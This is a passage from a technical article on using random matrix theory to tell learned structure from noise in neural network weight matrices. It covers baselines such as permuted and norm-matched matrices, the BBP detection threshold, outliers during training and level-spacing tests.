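These are good reasons to look for traps, but a trap is not always a defect. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors, accuracy in most cases either fell further or hardly changed. They call a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so the label also covers components that the network needs. They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but present this only as a screening result. Language models can have very large weights for reasons other than overfitting, so these traps may be unrelated to it.

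A spectrum can fit the MP law well overall and still contain traps. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) checks whether permuted spectra follow the MP law with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and counts traps separately. Seven traps among 200 singular values shift the cumulative distribution by only 3.5 percentage points, while the test rejects a sample of 200 independent values only if the gap reaches nearly 10 points. For the same reason, a finite number of traps can leave the limiting MP bulk intact, as *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) notes.

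### Rows and columns of unequal length

Permutation also mixes entries from large rows with entries from small ones. If the rows of W have different variances, the permuted matrix loses those differences, so they appear as structure in the comparison.

Unequal row variances can widen the bulk considerably, even when all entries are independent. If half the rows of the example matrix have entries typically three times as large as those in the other half, and the overall variance is still 0.0004, the two standard deviations are about 0.0089 and 0.0268. The bulk then widens from 0.64–1.92 to about 0.51–2.11. About 50 of the 1,024 singular values lie above 1.92, and all of them would count as outliers under an MP law based on the average variance.

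Unequal rows don't necessarily change what the network computes. Many networks apply a ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, doubling all the weights and any bias that feed into a neuron, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the output exactly the same but changes the singular values of both matrices.

A norm-matched random matrix absorbs such differences. The simplest version draws independent normal entries with mean zero, and gives the entry in row i and column j the variance

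(length of row i)² × (length of column j)² / (sum of all squared entries of W).

The expected squared length of every row and column then equals its value in the trained matrix. Alternatively, permuting the entries separately within each row preserves the row lengths and the distribution of entries in each row exactly, but evens out the column lengths. Flipping the sign of each entry at random preserves all the row and column lengths and leaves large entries in their original places, so this baseline retains the most structure from the trained matrix.

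Norm matching can also hide learned structure. A typical row of the example matrix has length 0.64. If one output neuron learns a strong feature and its row grows to length 4, W has a singular value of at least 4, and so does the norm-matched matrix, to a close approximation. The comparison then shows no outlier, even though training determined the direction of that row. The row and column lengths are therefore worth examining before they are matched, since a few unusually long rows or columns are common enough in language models to matter.

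### Products of random matrices

Some matrices that researchers want to analyse are products of two weight matrices. Attention is the main example, because the score between two tokens depends only on the product of a head's query matrix and the transpose of its key matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, where the query and key matrices are both 768 by 64, the product is a 768 by 768 matrix with at most 64 nonzero singular values.

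The product does not follow the MP law even if both factors are pure noise. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as work in progress, simulates this case with GPT-2's dimensions and σ = 1 in both factors. The simulated spectrum resembles an MP curve but is wider, with an upper edge beyond the MP limit. An analytical correction based on the moments of the product matches the simulation.

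For very large matrices with these proportions, the edges have exact formulas. Scaled to GPT-2's dimensions, they give the following ranges.

| Baseline for a random head, σ = 1 | Range of the bulk |
|---|---|
| Product of two random 768 by 64 factors (nonzero values) | 472 to 1,096 |
| MP law for one 768 by 64 matrix, scaled to the same mean square | 546 to 990 |
| MP law for a 768 by 768 matrix with the same entry variance | 0 to 443 |

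The second row is the closest MP approximation, but its upper edge is still 10% too low. The third row treats the product as an ordinary square matrix, which would put all 64 nonzero singular values of a purely random head above the edge. Permuting the entries of the product leads to the same mistake because it destroys the product's low rank. A permutation baseline requires permuting the query and key matrices separately before multiplying them.

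The post also uses a statistic that does not depend on σ, the normalized participation ratio. It is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by 64 times the sum of their fourth powers. It equals 1 if all 64 directions are equally strong and 1/64 if only one has any strength. The limiting value is about 0.86 for a random product and 0.92 for the scaled MP law, so using the MP law as the baseline would make even a random head look slightly concentrated. Most GPT-2 heads are close to the simulated value, while larger models have lower ratios, which means fewer strong directions per head.

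If the baseline uses fresh random factors, its difference from the trained product includes everything learned in the queries, the keys and their alignment. To isolate the alignment, one can keep both trained matrices and insert a random 64 by 64 rotation between them. Each matrix keeps its own singular values, so any remaining difference reflects how the queries align with the keys.

### Reshaping convolution kernels

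Convolutional layers in image networks apply the same small filters at every position of the input. Their weights form an array with four dimensions: output channels, input channels, height and width. Thamm and colleagues reshape these arrays into rectangular matrices before computing singular values. Martin and Mahoney point out that one could stack or reshape the arrays in various ways.

Each way gives a different q and a different edge. A layer with 128 output channels, 64 input channels and 3 by 3 filters has 73,728 weights, which fit into several shapes:

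| Arrangement | Matrix | q | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter positions grouped with input channels | 576 by 128 | 0.22 | 35.3σ |
| Filter positions grouped with output channels | 1,152 by 64 | 0.06 | 41.9σ |
| One matrix for each filter position | nine of 128 by 64 | 0.50 | 19.3σ |

The shape also affects which learned patterns stand out. Suppose that training adds one pattern of strength 30σ, the product of a vector over output channels and a vector over input channels and positions. In the first arrangement it is a single rank-one component. In the second it can split into as many as nine components, each of strength 10σ if all nine are equally strong. By Martin and Mahoney's formula for the spiked model, a component needs a strength of about 16.5σ to leave the bulk in either matrix. The same pattern can therefore produce a clear outlier in one arrangement and none in the other.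 A random kernel should be reshaped in the same way as the trained one, and a count of outliers means little unless the arrangement is also reported.

### The dispute over heavy tails

Researchers disagree about whether the long tails in the spectra of large networks follow a power law, and about what a power law would be a baseline for.

Martin and Mahoney fitted the tails of the distribution of the eigenvalues ν²/n with a power law, in which density is proportional to the eigenvalue raised to the power −α. For AlexNet's three fully connected layers, they found α = 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. More than 80% of the layers they examined in image and language networks had α between 2 and 4. They compared the power law with exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal curves, and with a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the end. In the image networks, one of the two power laws always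 fitted best, and in 10 of 32 layers it was the truncated one.

Thamm and colleagues tested the same idea with the Hill estimator, which measures the slope of the tail on logarithmic axes. Under a power law with α = 2.25, doubling the eigenvalue anywhere in the tail reduces the number of larger eigenvalues by a factor of about 2.4, so a plot of the estimated slope against position should have a long flat section. The plot for the second hidden layer of their main CIFAR-10 network had no flat section, although the departure from a power law was not obvious in a logarithmic plot of the distribution. They concluded from both the Hill plots and the p-values of power-law fits across a range of networks that most of the tails are not power laws.

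These results conflict less than they seem to. Martin and Mahoney test which of five curves fits best, and the best of five can still fit badly. Thamm and colleagues test whether the power law fits at all. Where a truncated power law fits best, both groups should expect a plain power law to fail. Martin and Mahoney also warn that the fitting method works reasonably well only for α between 1.5 and about 3.5, and many of their fitted values for the ResNet image networks are near the top of this range.

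The 2023 slides from Calculation Consulting still describe all large, well-trained modern networks as heavy-tailed, allowing truncated power laws. They also include an example from latent semantic analysis, which applies the SVD to a table of how often words occur in documents. For a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, the tail fits a power law with α = 2.2. If correlations in ordinary text can produce such a tail without a neural network, the tail is not specific to how networks train.

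Newer evidence further limits Martin and Mahoney's theory. In the one-billion-parameter models that Borodin and colleagues trained, attention heads developed a power-law tail by 20 billion tokens, as the theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens on, the heads' spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks that the theory does not describe. The feedforward layers stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse with more training even as the models improved. Borodin and colleagues conclude that such a tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. However, their experiments show only that the two occur together, which does not establish that the tail is necessary.

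A heavy-tailed random matrix is not a suitable baseline for "nothing learned", even if the trained matrix's spectrum follows a power law perfectly. The random matrix's entries are independent, but Martin and Mahoney use it to model a strongly correlated matrix, and they explicitly do not claim that trained entries have a heavy-tailed distribution. Using it as the null model would therefore treat the correlations they attribute to learning as noise. Randomly permuting the trained matrix's entries helps to show whether the tail comes from large entries, in which case it survives, or from their arrangement, in which case it disappears. Martin reports that it disappears in well-trained layers. A wide spread of row norms can also produce a long tail, so it is worth trying the norm-matched baseline before attributing the disappearance to correlations.

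### From question to baseline

A single matrix may need several of these comparisons. For example, if an outlier stands out against an MP law but not against a norm-matched matrix, it reflects the size of particular rows or columns.

| Question | Baseline | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the spectrum changed since initialization? | Step-0 checkpoint, or a fresh draw with the exact recipe | Nothing that training did, apart from chance differences in a fresh draw |
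| What did the updates add? | MP law, applied to W − cW₀ | Shrinkage of the initial weights and noise-like updates |
| Does W have directions stronger than its own noise? | MP law with fitted σ | Uniform changes of scale and noise with equal variance |
| Does the arrangement of the entries matter? | Permuted entries | The distribution of the entries, including large ones and a nonzero mean |
| Are there huge entries or a shifted mean? | MP law, applied to the permuted matrix | Moderate changes in the distribution of the entries |
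| Are rows or columns related beyond their sizes? | Norm-matched random matrix | Rows and columns that grew or shrank |
| Does an attention head favour certain query–key directions? | Product of random query and key matrices | The widening that multiplication causes |
| Do a head's queries and keys align with each other? | Trained factors with a random rotation between them | The singular values of each factor |
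| Does a convolution kernel have learned structure? | Random kernel with the same reshaping | The effect of the chosen shape on q and the edge |

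## How strong a learned signal must be to show in the spectrum

A singular value above the corrected edge is evidence that W contains something besides noise. The absence of such a value doesn't show that W is only noise, because a component below the BBP threshold doesn't move the edge of the bulk. This threshold is fairly high. In the spiked model, it is 0.905 for the 4,096 by 1,024 example with σ = 0.02, almost half the upper edge of the bulk.

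Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found this kind of threshold in 2005 for the eigenvalues of covariance matrices. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived the threshold for the singular values of rectangular matrices, which is the one that applies to weights.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the signal has a single component, so that W = θuvᵀ + N, where u and v are unit vectors in the output and input spaces and N is the noise. Let ν be a singular value of W outside the bulk, with left and right singular vectors ũ and ṽ. The overlaps between the true and measured directions are a = uᵀũ and b = vᵀṽ.

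1. By definition, Wṽ = νũ and Wᵀũ = νṽ. Substituting for W gives Nṽ + θbu = νũ and Nᵀũ + θav = νṽ.
2. Eliminating ṽ leaves (ν²I − NNᵀ)ũ = θνbu + θaNv.
3. Since ν is not a singular value of N, we can invert the matrix on the left and take the inner product with u. If u and v are unrelated to N, the term containing both of them vanishes as the matrix grows, and the other term becomes an average over all directions. The result is a = θbL(ν), where L(ν) is the average of ν/(ν² − s²) over the n left singular directions of N, and s is the singular value in each direction (zero for n − m of them).
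4. The same steps on the input side give b = θaR(ν), where R(ν) is the corresponding average over the m right singular directions.

Multiplying the two results gives the outlier equation:

L(ν) R(ν) = 1/θ².

Above the bulk, both averages are positive, and both shrink as ν grows. Their product is therefore largest at the upper edge, where it equals 1/(σ²√(nm)) for MP noise. A solution exists only if 1/θ² is smaller than this, which means

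θ > σ(nm)^(1/4).

In the example, the BBP threshold is 0.02 × (4,096 × 1,024)^(1/4), or about 0.905. For a square matrix, the threshold is half the upper edge, so the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with an edge at 2.56 can contain a component of strength 1.28 that doesn't show in the spectrum.

A threshold exists because the MP density falls to zero gradually at the edge, which keeps the product finite there. In a random orthogonal matrix, by contrast, all the singular values equal 1, so the product grows without limit near 1 and a component of any strength produces an outlier.

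Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove the result for any fixed number of components, using the determinant of a small matrix instead of the two equations above. Each component has to pass the threshold by itself. Their calculation does not apply when the number of components grows with the matrix, as it may when a network stores many weak features.

### Where the outlier lies and where it points

For MP noise, we can solve the outlier equation explicitly. A component above the threshold appears at

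ν = √[(θ² + σ²n)(θ² + σ²m)] / θ.

For θ = 1.5 in the example, ν is √(3.888 × 2.660)/1.5 ≈ 2.14. The outlier is 43% larger than the component that caused it because the measured singular vectors also include noise aligned with them. Denoising methods invert this formula to estimate θ from ν.

The measured directions are off as well. Writing θ_c for the threshold, the squared overlaps are

b² = [1 − (θ_c/θ)⁴] × θ²/(θ² + σ²m) on the input side, and

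a² = [1 − (θ_c/θ)⁴] × θ²/(θ² + σ²n) on the output side.

The last factor in each formula is the squared overlap we would get if we already knew the other direction. For example, if we knew v, we could estimate u by computing Wv, which equals θu plus a noise vector of length about σ√n = 1.28. The squared overlap of that estimate with u would be θ²/(θ² + σ²n), or 0.58 for θ = 1.5. The factor in brackets, 0.87 here, lowers the squared overlap further because we have to estimate both directions from W alone.

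The resulting squared overlap is 0.73 on the 1,024-dimensional side and 0.50 on the 4,096-dimensional side. The right singular vector is therefore about 31 degrees from the true input direction, and the left one is about 45 degrees from the true output direction. The longer side is always noisier because noise has more dimensions to occupy. Even though this outlier is far above the bulk, anyone who interprets its left vector as a feature is interpreting a vector whose squared length is half noise.

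| Signal strength θ | Top singular value | Squared overlap, 1,024 side | Squared overlap, 4,096 side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.920 (edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.928 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 1.988 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 2.144 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 2.493 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 5.0 | 5.203 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These results are limits for large matrices. In a finite matrix, the overlap below the threshold is small rather than zero, and the practical detection limit is a little above the threshold of 0.905. A component of strength θ = 1.0 moves the top singular value to 1.928, barely past the 95% Tracy–Widom cutoff of 1.924. Testing 1,000 matrices at once requires a stricter cutoff of 1.937, which the predicted singular value reaches at about θ = 1.04, 15% above the threshold. The outlier also fluctuates around its predicted position, so reliable detection requires a strength slightly above 1.04.

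When components have equal strength, the theorem guarantees only that each measured vector overlaps with the space spanned by the true directions. Two equally strong features can therefore appear as two arbitrary mixtures of both, and the spectrum cannot be used to separate them.

### No outliers below the lower edge

The same equation rules out lower outliers in this model. If ν is below every singular value of the noise, R(ν) is negative and L(ν) is positive, so their product is negative and can't equal 1/θ².

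In the example, the product runs from −0.61 near ν = 0 to −1.22 at the lower edge, ν = 0.64, so no real θ satisfies the equation in this range. Adding an independent component to MP noise can push a singular value above the upper edge of the noise spectrum, but cannot push one below the lower edge.

How strong a learned component must be to show depends on the kind of noise. If the noise matrix N is a random orthogonal matrix, its singular values all equal 1, and adding a component of strength θ produces two outliers, at (√(θ² + 4) + θ)/2 and (√(θ² + 4) − θ)/2. For θ = 1.5, these are 2.0 and 0.5. Both values differ from 1 for any θ above 0, so a minimum-strength threshold is of no use for a layer whose initial matrix was orthogonal, as some initialization methods make it.

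An unusually small singular value in a trained rectangular matrix therefore needs a different explanation. The noise may have unequal variances, which widens the bulk at both ends, or the learned part may depend on the noise. Suppose training weakens the direction that W₀ stretches least, lowering its singular value from 0.64 to 0.34. The new value is a lower outlier, produced by a learned component of strength 0.3 that is perfectly aligned with the initial weights.

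### What a hidden component can still do

A component below the threshold is still in the matrix, but it does not show at the top of the spectrum. In the example with θ = 0.8, the top singular value stays at 1.92, and in the large-matrix limit the top singular vectors are unrelated to u and v. The component adds 0.64 to the sum of the squared singular values, which is about 1,678. That sum varies by about 1.2 from one noise matrix to the next, so it does not reliably reveal the component either.

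Anyone who knows the directions u and v can measure the component easily. The number uᵀWv equals 0.8 plus noise with standard deviation 0.02, so it is 40 standard deviations from zero. Even a component of strength 0.06, a fifteenth of the threshold, would be three standard deviations from zero. Knowing v alone is nearly as good. The length of Wv is about 1.51, compared with 1.28 ± 0.014 for a direction unrelated to the signal.

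Such directions can come from the data. For example, someone with the training images could test the difference between the average inputs of two classes. The network doesn't have to search for v either, because an input along v shifts the layer's output by 0.8 along u, while the noise typically contributes only about 0.02 in that direction. If later layers have learned to respond to u, the component affects the network's output even though it produces no outlier.

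A signal too weak to produce an outlier in the spectrum can still be easy to see in the weights themselves. For example, a signal consisting of a single entry of size 0.8 is 40 times the standard deviation of the other entries and obvious in a list of the weights, but it produces no outlier because its strength is below the threshold of 0.905.

### Subtracting the initial weights

The threshold is proportional to σ, so removing known noise from the matrix lowers the threshold. Knowing the initial weights W₀ makes this possible. With W = cW₀ + U as before, where c is the shrinkage from weight decay, subtracting cW₀ leaves only the updates U. The noise in U then sets the detection limit.

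How much this helps depends on using the right c. Suppose c = 0.35, the entries of W₀ have standard deviation 0.02, and the updates have added independent noise with standard deviation 0.002.

| Matrix analysed | Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.0073 | 0.33 |
| W − W₀ | 0.0132 | 0.60 |
| W − 0.35W₀ | 0.0020 | 0.09 |

Subtracting all of W₀ makes detection worse than subtracting nothing, and in general it helps only if c is above one half. Subtracting the correct multiple, cW₀, lowers the threshold by a factor of more than three. An error of 0.02 in the estimate of c raises the threshold only from 0.091 to 0.092.

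The gain is largest when the weights have barely moved, as in the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues. An exact example comes from Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*. They study a linear student network that learns to reproduce a linear teacher W*, using gradient descent on unlimited, uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. After t steps of size ε, the student's matrix is

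W(t) = (1 − ε)ᵗ W₀ + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] W*.

In this model, the initial weights shrink by a factor of 1 − ε at each step, even without weight decay. Subtracting (1 − ε)ᵗ W₀ from the weights after t steps leaves a noiseless multiple of the teacher, so the learned part is visible after the first step. If W₀ is unknown, the learned part can be detected only once an outlier appears in the spectrum.

### When the outlier appears during training

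The formula for W(t) shows how long that wait is. The noise shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at every step, and the threshold shrinks with it, while the learned component grows. If the teacher has a single component of strength θ*, the two meet at

t_c = ln(1 + θ_c/θ*) / [−ln(1 − ε)],

where θ_c is the threshold for the initial matrix. With the example matrix, a teacher of strength 1.5 and ε = 0.01, the outlier appears at about step 47. By then the student has already learned 38% of the teacher, and the learned component has a strength of about 0.56. That is well below the original threshold of 0.905, because the noise has shrunk in the meantime. A teacher of strength 0.5, which would stay hidden in the original noise forever, emerges at about step 103.

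Park and colleagues call this a dynamical BBP transition. In the linear model, the transition always happens eventually if the step size is between 0 and 1. In their simulations with 100 by 200 matrices, the top eigenvalue after one step stayed at the edge of the bulk for small step sizes and followed the predicted outlier position for larger ones.

The theory gets weaker as the setting gets more realistic. For networks with nonlinear layers, they derive the transition only for the first training step and the first layer. When the number of examples is limited, the data also add noise, and an outlier may exist only at intermediate step sizes because a larger step enlarges both the signal and the bulk. For stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, they derive how noise in the updates balances the pull towards the minimum. They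 only sketch the argument from that balance to a heavy-tailed spectrum, and describe it as "highly heuristic".

They ran one test on real data. They trained a network with one hidden layer to predict people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset, varying the step size and the initial variance. The "teacher" is unknown here, so they compared networks trained from different random starting points. If the leading singular vectors reflect the data rather than the initial noise, they should span similar spaces in every run. For k directions in a D-dimensional input space, unrelated runs would have an average squared overlap of k/D.

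The overlap was far above this level for a wide range of k when training worked well, but stayed at the random level when the step size was too small. This supports the general picture for the first layer but doesn't test the formula for t_c.

Agreement between runs can mislead, because a reproducible leading direction can come from the inputs alone. In the same experiment, at step sizes that were somewhat too large, the leading direction again agreed across runs, but it closely matched the leading principal component of the photographs, which is the main way they vary. The network predicted age poorly at these step sizes.

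### Outliers that disappear again

In the linear model above, an outlier stays once it has appeared. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) changed this model by adding random errors to the training targets and letting the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. They found that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the outlier can return to the bulk.

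In their main example, half of the input directions have strength λ = 1 and the other half have λ = 0.1. By time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λ²t) of the teacher in each direction. At t = 10, this is nearly all of it in the strong directions but less than 10% in the weak ones. The network also fits the errors in the targets and divides them by λ, so the fitted errors in the weak directions are eventually magnified tenfold. These errors appear late in training, widen the bulk, and can cover an outlier that the strong directions produced much earlier.

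A weak teacher never produces an outlier, a strong one produces a permanent outlier, and one of intermediate strength produces an outlier only for a limited time during training. The measured direction is closest to the true one at some point in this window, which is one explanation of why stopping training early can help. The window does not exist when all input directions are equally strong.

In the formula for the trained matrix, the teacher's part keeps growing after the outlier disappears, until it is complete. At the end of training, the matrix contains more of the teacher than it did while the outlier was visible, but also far more fitted error. A finished model with no outlier may therefore still contain a component that was once easy to see and has since grown stronger.

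Uneven inputs also complicate the subtraction of initial weights. W₀ shrinks by a factor of exp(−λ²t) in each input direction, so at t = 10 almost none of it is left in the strong directions, while about 90% remains in the weak ones. No single c removes both parts. Someone who knows the inputs can compute the right factor for each direction, but regressing W on W₀ gives only one compromise value.

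Coeurdoux and colleagues checked all this in simulations, including some with a continuous range of input strengths, but not on real networks. They analysed the eigenvalues of W plus its transpose, which are easier to calculate than singular values, so their numerical thresholds don't apply directly to W.

### When the learned part depends on the noise

Step 3 of the derivation assumed that u and v are unrelated to N. This assumption is false in a deep network, because every training update depends on weights that still include the initial noise.

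Suppose that training adds a component of strength 0.1 exactly along the top singular vectors of the example's noise matrix. The top singular value rises from 1.92 to 2.02 and becomes a clear outlier, although the component is only a ninth as strong as the BBP threshold of 0.905 requires. That threshold applies to components unrelated to the noise, so an outlier just above the edge doesn't prove that the component behind it reaches the threshold.

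In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) replaced the independence assumption with equations that track how the learned directions and the initial weights influence each other throughout training. For very wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps, they found that the bulk stays exactly where it was at initialization. The outliers are the solutions of a new equation with additional terms for these dependencies. In a small nonlinear network with three hidden layers, the equation accurately predicted how the largest outliers grew.

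Solving it for realistic networks usually takes too much computation, so for those they checked only the general pattern, in which the MP bulk stays fixed while a few singular values leave it. ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern over thousands of training steps, in much the same way for widths between 256 and 2,048.

The description of the spectrum as a fixed bulk with a few outliers failed on two harder tasks. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the bulk shifted left and grew a tail past the MP edge. The effect was even stronger in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens of web text, whose spectra did not fit the description at any width tested.

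Lauditi and colleagues suspect that the number of outputs is responsible. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but a language model has roughly 50,000 possible output tokens, and the layers in one of the tested models were only 768 wide. If every output contributes a learned direction, the learned part has too many components to count as low-rank. They showed that in a linear network, one training step with this many outputs makes the bulk deviate from the MP law. They have not extended the calculation to a full training run, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

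In language models, a σ fitted to the weight matrix includes learned components as well as noise. The threshold σ(nm)^(1/4) is then closer to the strength a signal needs to stand out from everything else in the matrix, rather than from noise alone.

### Attention trained to its minimum

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) handles a learned part of high rank more directly. It studies one attention head whose query and key matrices are the same. The head learns, with weight decay, from random sequences produced by a target attention matrix S₀. The paper calculates what the weights look like at the lowest possible loss instead of following the training process.

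At that minimum, the product of the weight matrix with its transpose has the same spectrum as a matrix made by a simple recipe:

1. Start from the target S₀.
2. Add a symmetric random matrix of noise level δ, whose own eigenvalues fill a band from −2δ to 2δ.
3. Subtract a constant ε from every eigenvalue and set the negative ones to zero.
4. Multiply everything by a constant.

More training data lowers δ, and weaker weight decay lowers ε. When the target has only a few strong components, step 2 is the BBP problem for symmetric matrices. A target eigenvalue s produces an outlier only if it exceeds δ, and the outlier lies at s + δ²/s. With δ = 1, an eigenvalue of 3 produces an outlier at 3.33, above the bulk edge at 2, but an eigenvalue of 0.8 produces none. If ε = 1.5, step 3 moves the outlier to 1.83 and the bulk edge to 0.5. If ε were above 2, the whole bulk would vanish and only outliers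 would remain. Weight decay can therefore remove the visible noise, but the eigenvalue of 0.8 would still produce no outlier.

The noise in this model comes from learning on a limited number of examples. Once the network has reached the minimum, its weights no longer depend on the initial weights W₀, so subtracting any multiple of W₀ would only add noise. By contrast, all the noise in the linear model of Park and colleagues comes from W₀, and subtraction removes it completely. Which model is closer to a real network depends on how long the network was trained and how much of W₀ survives.

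The bulk can contain real parts of the task as well as noise. Boncoraglio and colleagues describe its small eigenvalues as "pure noise arising from finite samples", but one of the four terms in their breakdown of the test error counts target eigenvalues that the head has not yet separated from the bulk. The error falls as more data separate them.

They also consider targets whose eigenvalues follow a power law. As the amount of data grows, the head recovers the eigenvalues one after another, strongest first. With enough data, the recovered eigenvalues can form a heavy tail instead of a few isolated spikes. The tail in this model reflects the structure of the task, so task structure is another possible source of the tails that Martin and Mahoney attributed to correlations built up in training.

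The predicted spectra agreed with simulations that used the Adam optimizer to train the head on artificial data, with token vectors of 200 to 400 dimensions. The derivation is not fully rigorous, and the results for power-law targets rest on an additional conjecture. For real transformers, Boncoraglio and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement with spectra published by other researchers, so the formula for the spectrum remains untested on a trained language model.

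## Testing level spacings and singular vectors for randomness

A learned component below the BBP threshold barely changes the histogram of singular values. Random matrices have two finer properties that we can check. Neighbouring singular values tend not to be very close together, and the entries of each singular vector look like draws from a normal distribution. Neither property depends on the exact shape of the bulk, so the tests don't require an estimate of σ. These tests supplied much of the early evidence that trained weight matrices are mostly random. However, a matrix can pass both tests even after training has changed it a lot.

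### Unfolding and the Wigner surmise

The singular values of a random matrix rarely fall very close together, whereas points scattered independently along a line often do. Physicists call this effect level repulsion. The simplest analogue is a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues differ by √[(a − c)² + 4b²], so they coincide only if both a = c and b = 0.

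Wigner's guess about nuclear energy levels, now called the Wigner surmise, gives the density of the gaps as

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4),

where s is the gap divided by the average gap. Under the surmise, about 0.8% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average. For independent points, the density is exp(−s) and the share is 9.5%.

The average gap varies across a spectrum. In the 4,096 by 1,024 example with σ = 0.02, it is about 0.001 in the middle of the bulk and roughly ten times as large near the upper edge. Unfolding removes this variation by stretching the axis until the average gap is 1 everywhere. Thamm and colleagues proceed as follows:

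1. Smooth the spectrum by Gaussian broadening with a window of 15, as in the fits to the MP law.
2. Replace each singular value ν with ξ, the number of singular values that the smoothed density places below ν.
3. Compute the gaps between neighbouring values of ξ.
4. Compare the cumulative distribution of the gaps with that of the surmise in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test.
5. Fit a Brody distribution, whose density is proportional to s^β exp(−Bs^(1+β)), where β fixes B. A β of 0 means independent points and a β of 1 gives the surmise. Refitting to resampled gaps provides an error bar.

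These steps look only at immediate neighbours. The number variance covers longer distances. To compute it, place intervals of length l at random positions along the unfolded spectrum, count the singular values in each, and average the squared difference between the count and l. Independent points give a number variance of l. For a random matrix it is approximately

(2/π²)[ln(2πl) + γ + 1 − π²/8],

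where γ ≈ 0.577. For l = 10, this is 0.91 instead of 10, so the count in an interval of that length is usually within one of its average.

The smoothing window affects both results. If it is very narrow, the smoothed density follows every gap, and unfolding makes all the gaps look alike. If it is very wide, real changes in density remain after unfolding and look like unusual gaps. The number variance is also unreliable for intervals much longer than the window, so a window of 15 gives little information about correlations across hundreds of singular values.

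### Gaps in trained image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues applied these tests to 22 layers from image classifiers. They trained the fully connected networks MLP512 and MLP1024 and the small convolutional network miniAlexNet on CIFAR-10. They also downloaded AlexNet and two versions of the deeper network VGG, all pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Layers tested | KS p-values | Fitted Brody β |
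|---|---|---|---|
| MLP512, three training runs | 9 | 0.35–0.99 | 0.79–1.04 |
| MLP1024 | 3 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.91–1.03 |
| miniAlexNet | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AlexNet | 3 | 0.16–0.67 | 0.83–0.96 |
| VGG16 | 3 | 0.31–0.92 | 0.92–0.99 |
| VGG19 | 3 | 0.38–0.65 | 0.92–0.97 |

The test did not reject the surmise for any layer at the 5% level. The number variance also grew logarithmically with l, as it does for random matrices. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of the weights remain random after training.

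The agreement is good but imperfect. The fitted β averages 0.94 and is below 1 in 18 of the 22 layers. Training may have caused this small deviation, but so may the unfolding or the surmise, which is exact only for 2 by 2 matrices. Fits to untrained matrices of the same sizes would help settle this. The p-values average 0.62, whereas correct p-values for random matrices would average 0.5. The standard KS tables are only approximate here because unfolding fixes the average gap and because neighbouring gaps are correlated. Running the whole procedure on simulated random matrices gives a more reliable cutoff.

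The test also rejects only when the deviation is large. A layer with 512 singular values has 511 gaps, for which the standard 5% cutoff for the KS distance is about 0.06. The KS distance between the surmise and the distribution for independent points is 0.216, so about 28% of the gaps would have to come from independent points for the expected distance to reach the cutoff.

Some learned structures would produce such a deviation. If a layer split into two blocks that process separate inputs and feed separate outputs, singular values from different blocks would not repel each other, so very small gaps would become common. Reshaping a convolution kernel into a matrix does not necessarily hide this effect. Thamm and colleagues stacked 100 random diagonal matrices into a four-dimensional array and reshaped it the same way they reshaped their kernels, and the gaps still followed the distribution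 for independent points.

But the gaps did not distinguish lazy networks from rich ones. All three networks in the comparison of learning regimes passed both tests, even though the rich network had many more large singular values than the lazy one.

### Gradient noise also produces repulsion

A layer can pass the spacing tests either because training left the bulk of its spectrum unchanged or because noise from training produced the same spacings. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, explain the second case with Freeman Dyson's description of how a matrix's eigenvalues move as random changes to the matrix accumulate.

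In stochastic gradient descent, the average gradient over a batch differs from the average over all the data by a random error, which shrinks like 1/√B for a batch of size B. With learning rate η, each step therefore adds noise of size η/√B to the weights. If xᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value, its change in one step is

ηKᵢ + (η²/B) Σⱼ gᵢ²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (η/√B) √2 gᵢzᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other squared singular values. The first term is the pull of the loss, which carries the learning. The last is a random kick, with zᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution and gᵢ depending on how noisy the gradients are. The middle term pushes neighbours apart, and more strongly the closer they are. The 2 by 2 matrix shows why noise has this effect. Whatever its sign, a random off-diagonal entry b can only widen the gap between the eigenvalues.

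If training continues until the pull, the repulsion and the kicks balance, the spread of the eigenvalues depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. Aarts and colleagues checked this in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a generative model with one visible and one hidden layer. Its weight matrix was 10 by 10, and the target had ten known eigenvalues, eight of which formed four pairs of equal values. They trained 7,500 copies for each combination of learning rate and batch size. The copies learned the positions of the pairs, but repulsion split each pair into two unequal values. Across copies, the gaps within a pair followed the Wigner surmise, and the average gap grew in proportion to √(η/B).

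In this experiment, the data determined where the eigenvalues lay, but the gaps between them still looked random. Gaps that follow the Wigner surmise therefore don't show that a singular value is left over from initialization.

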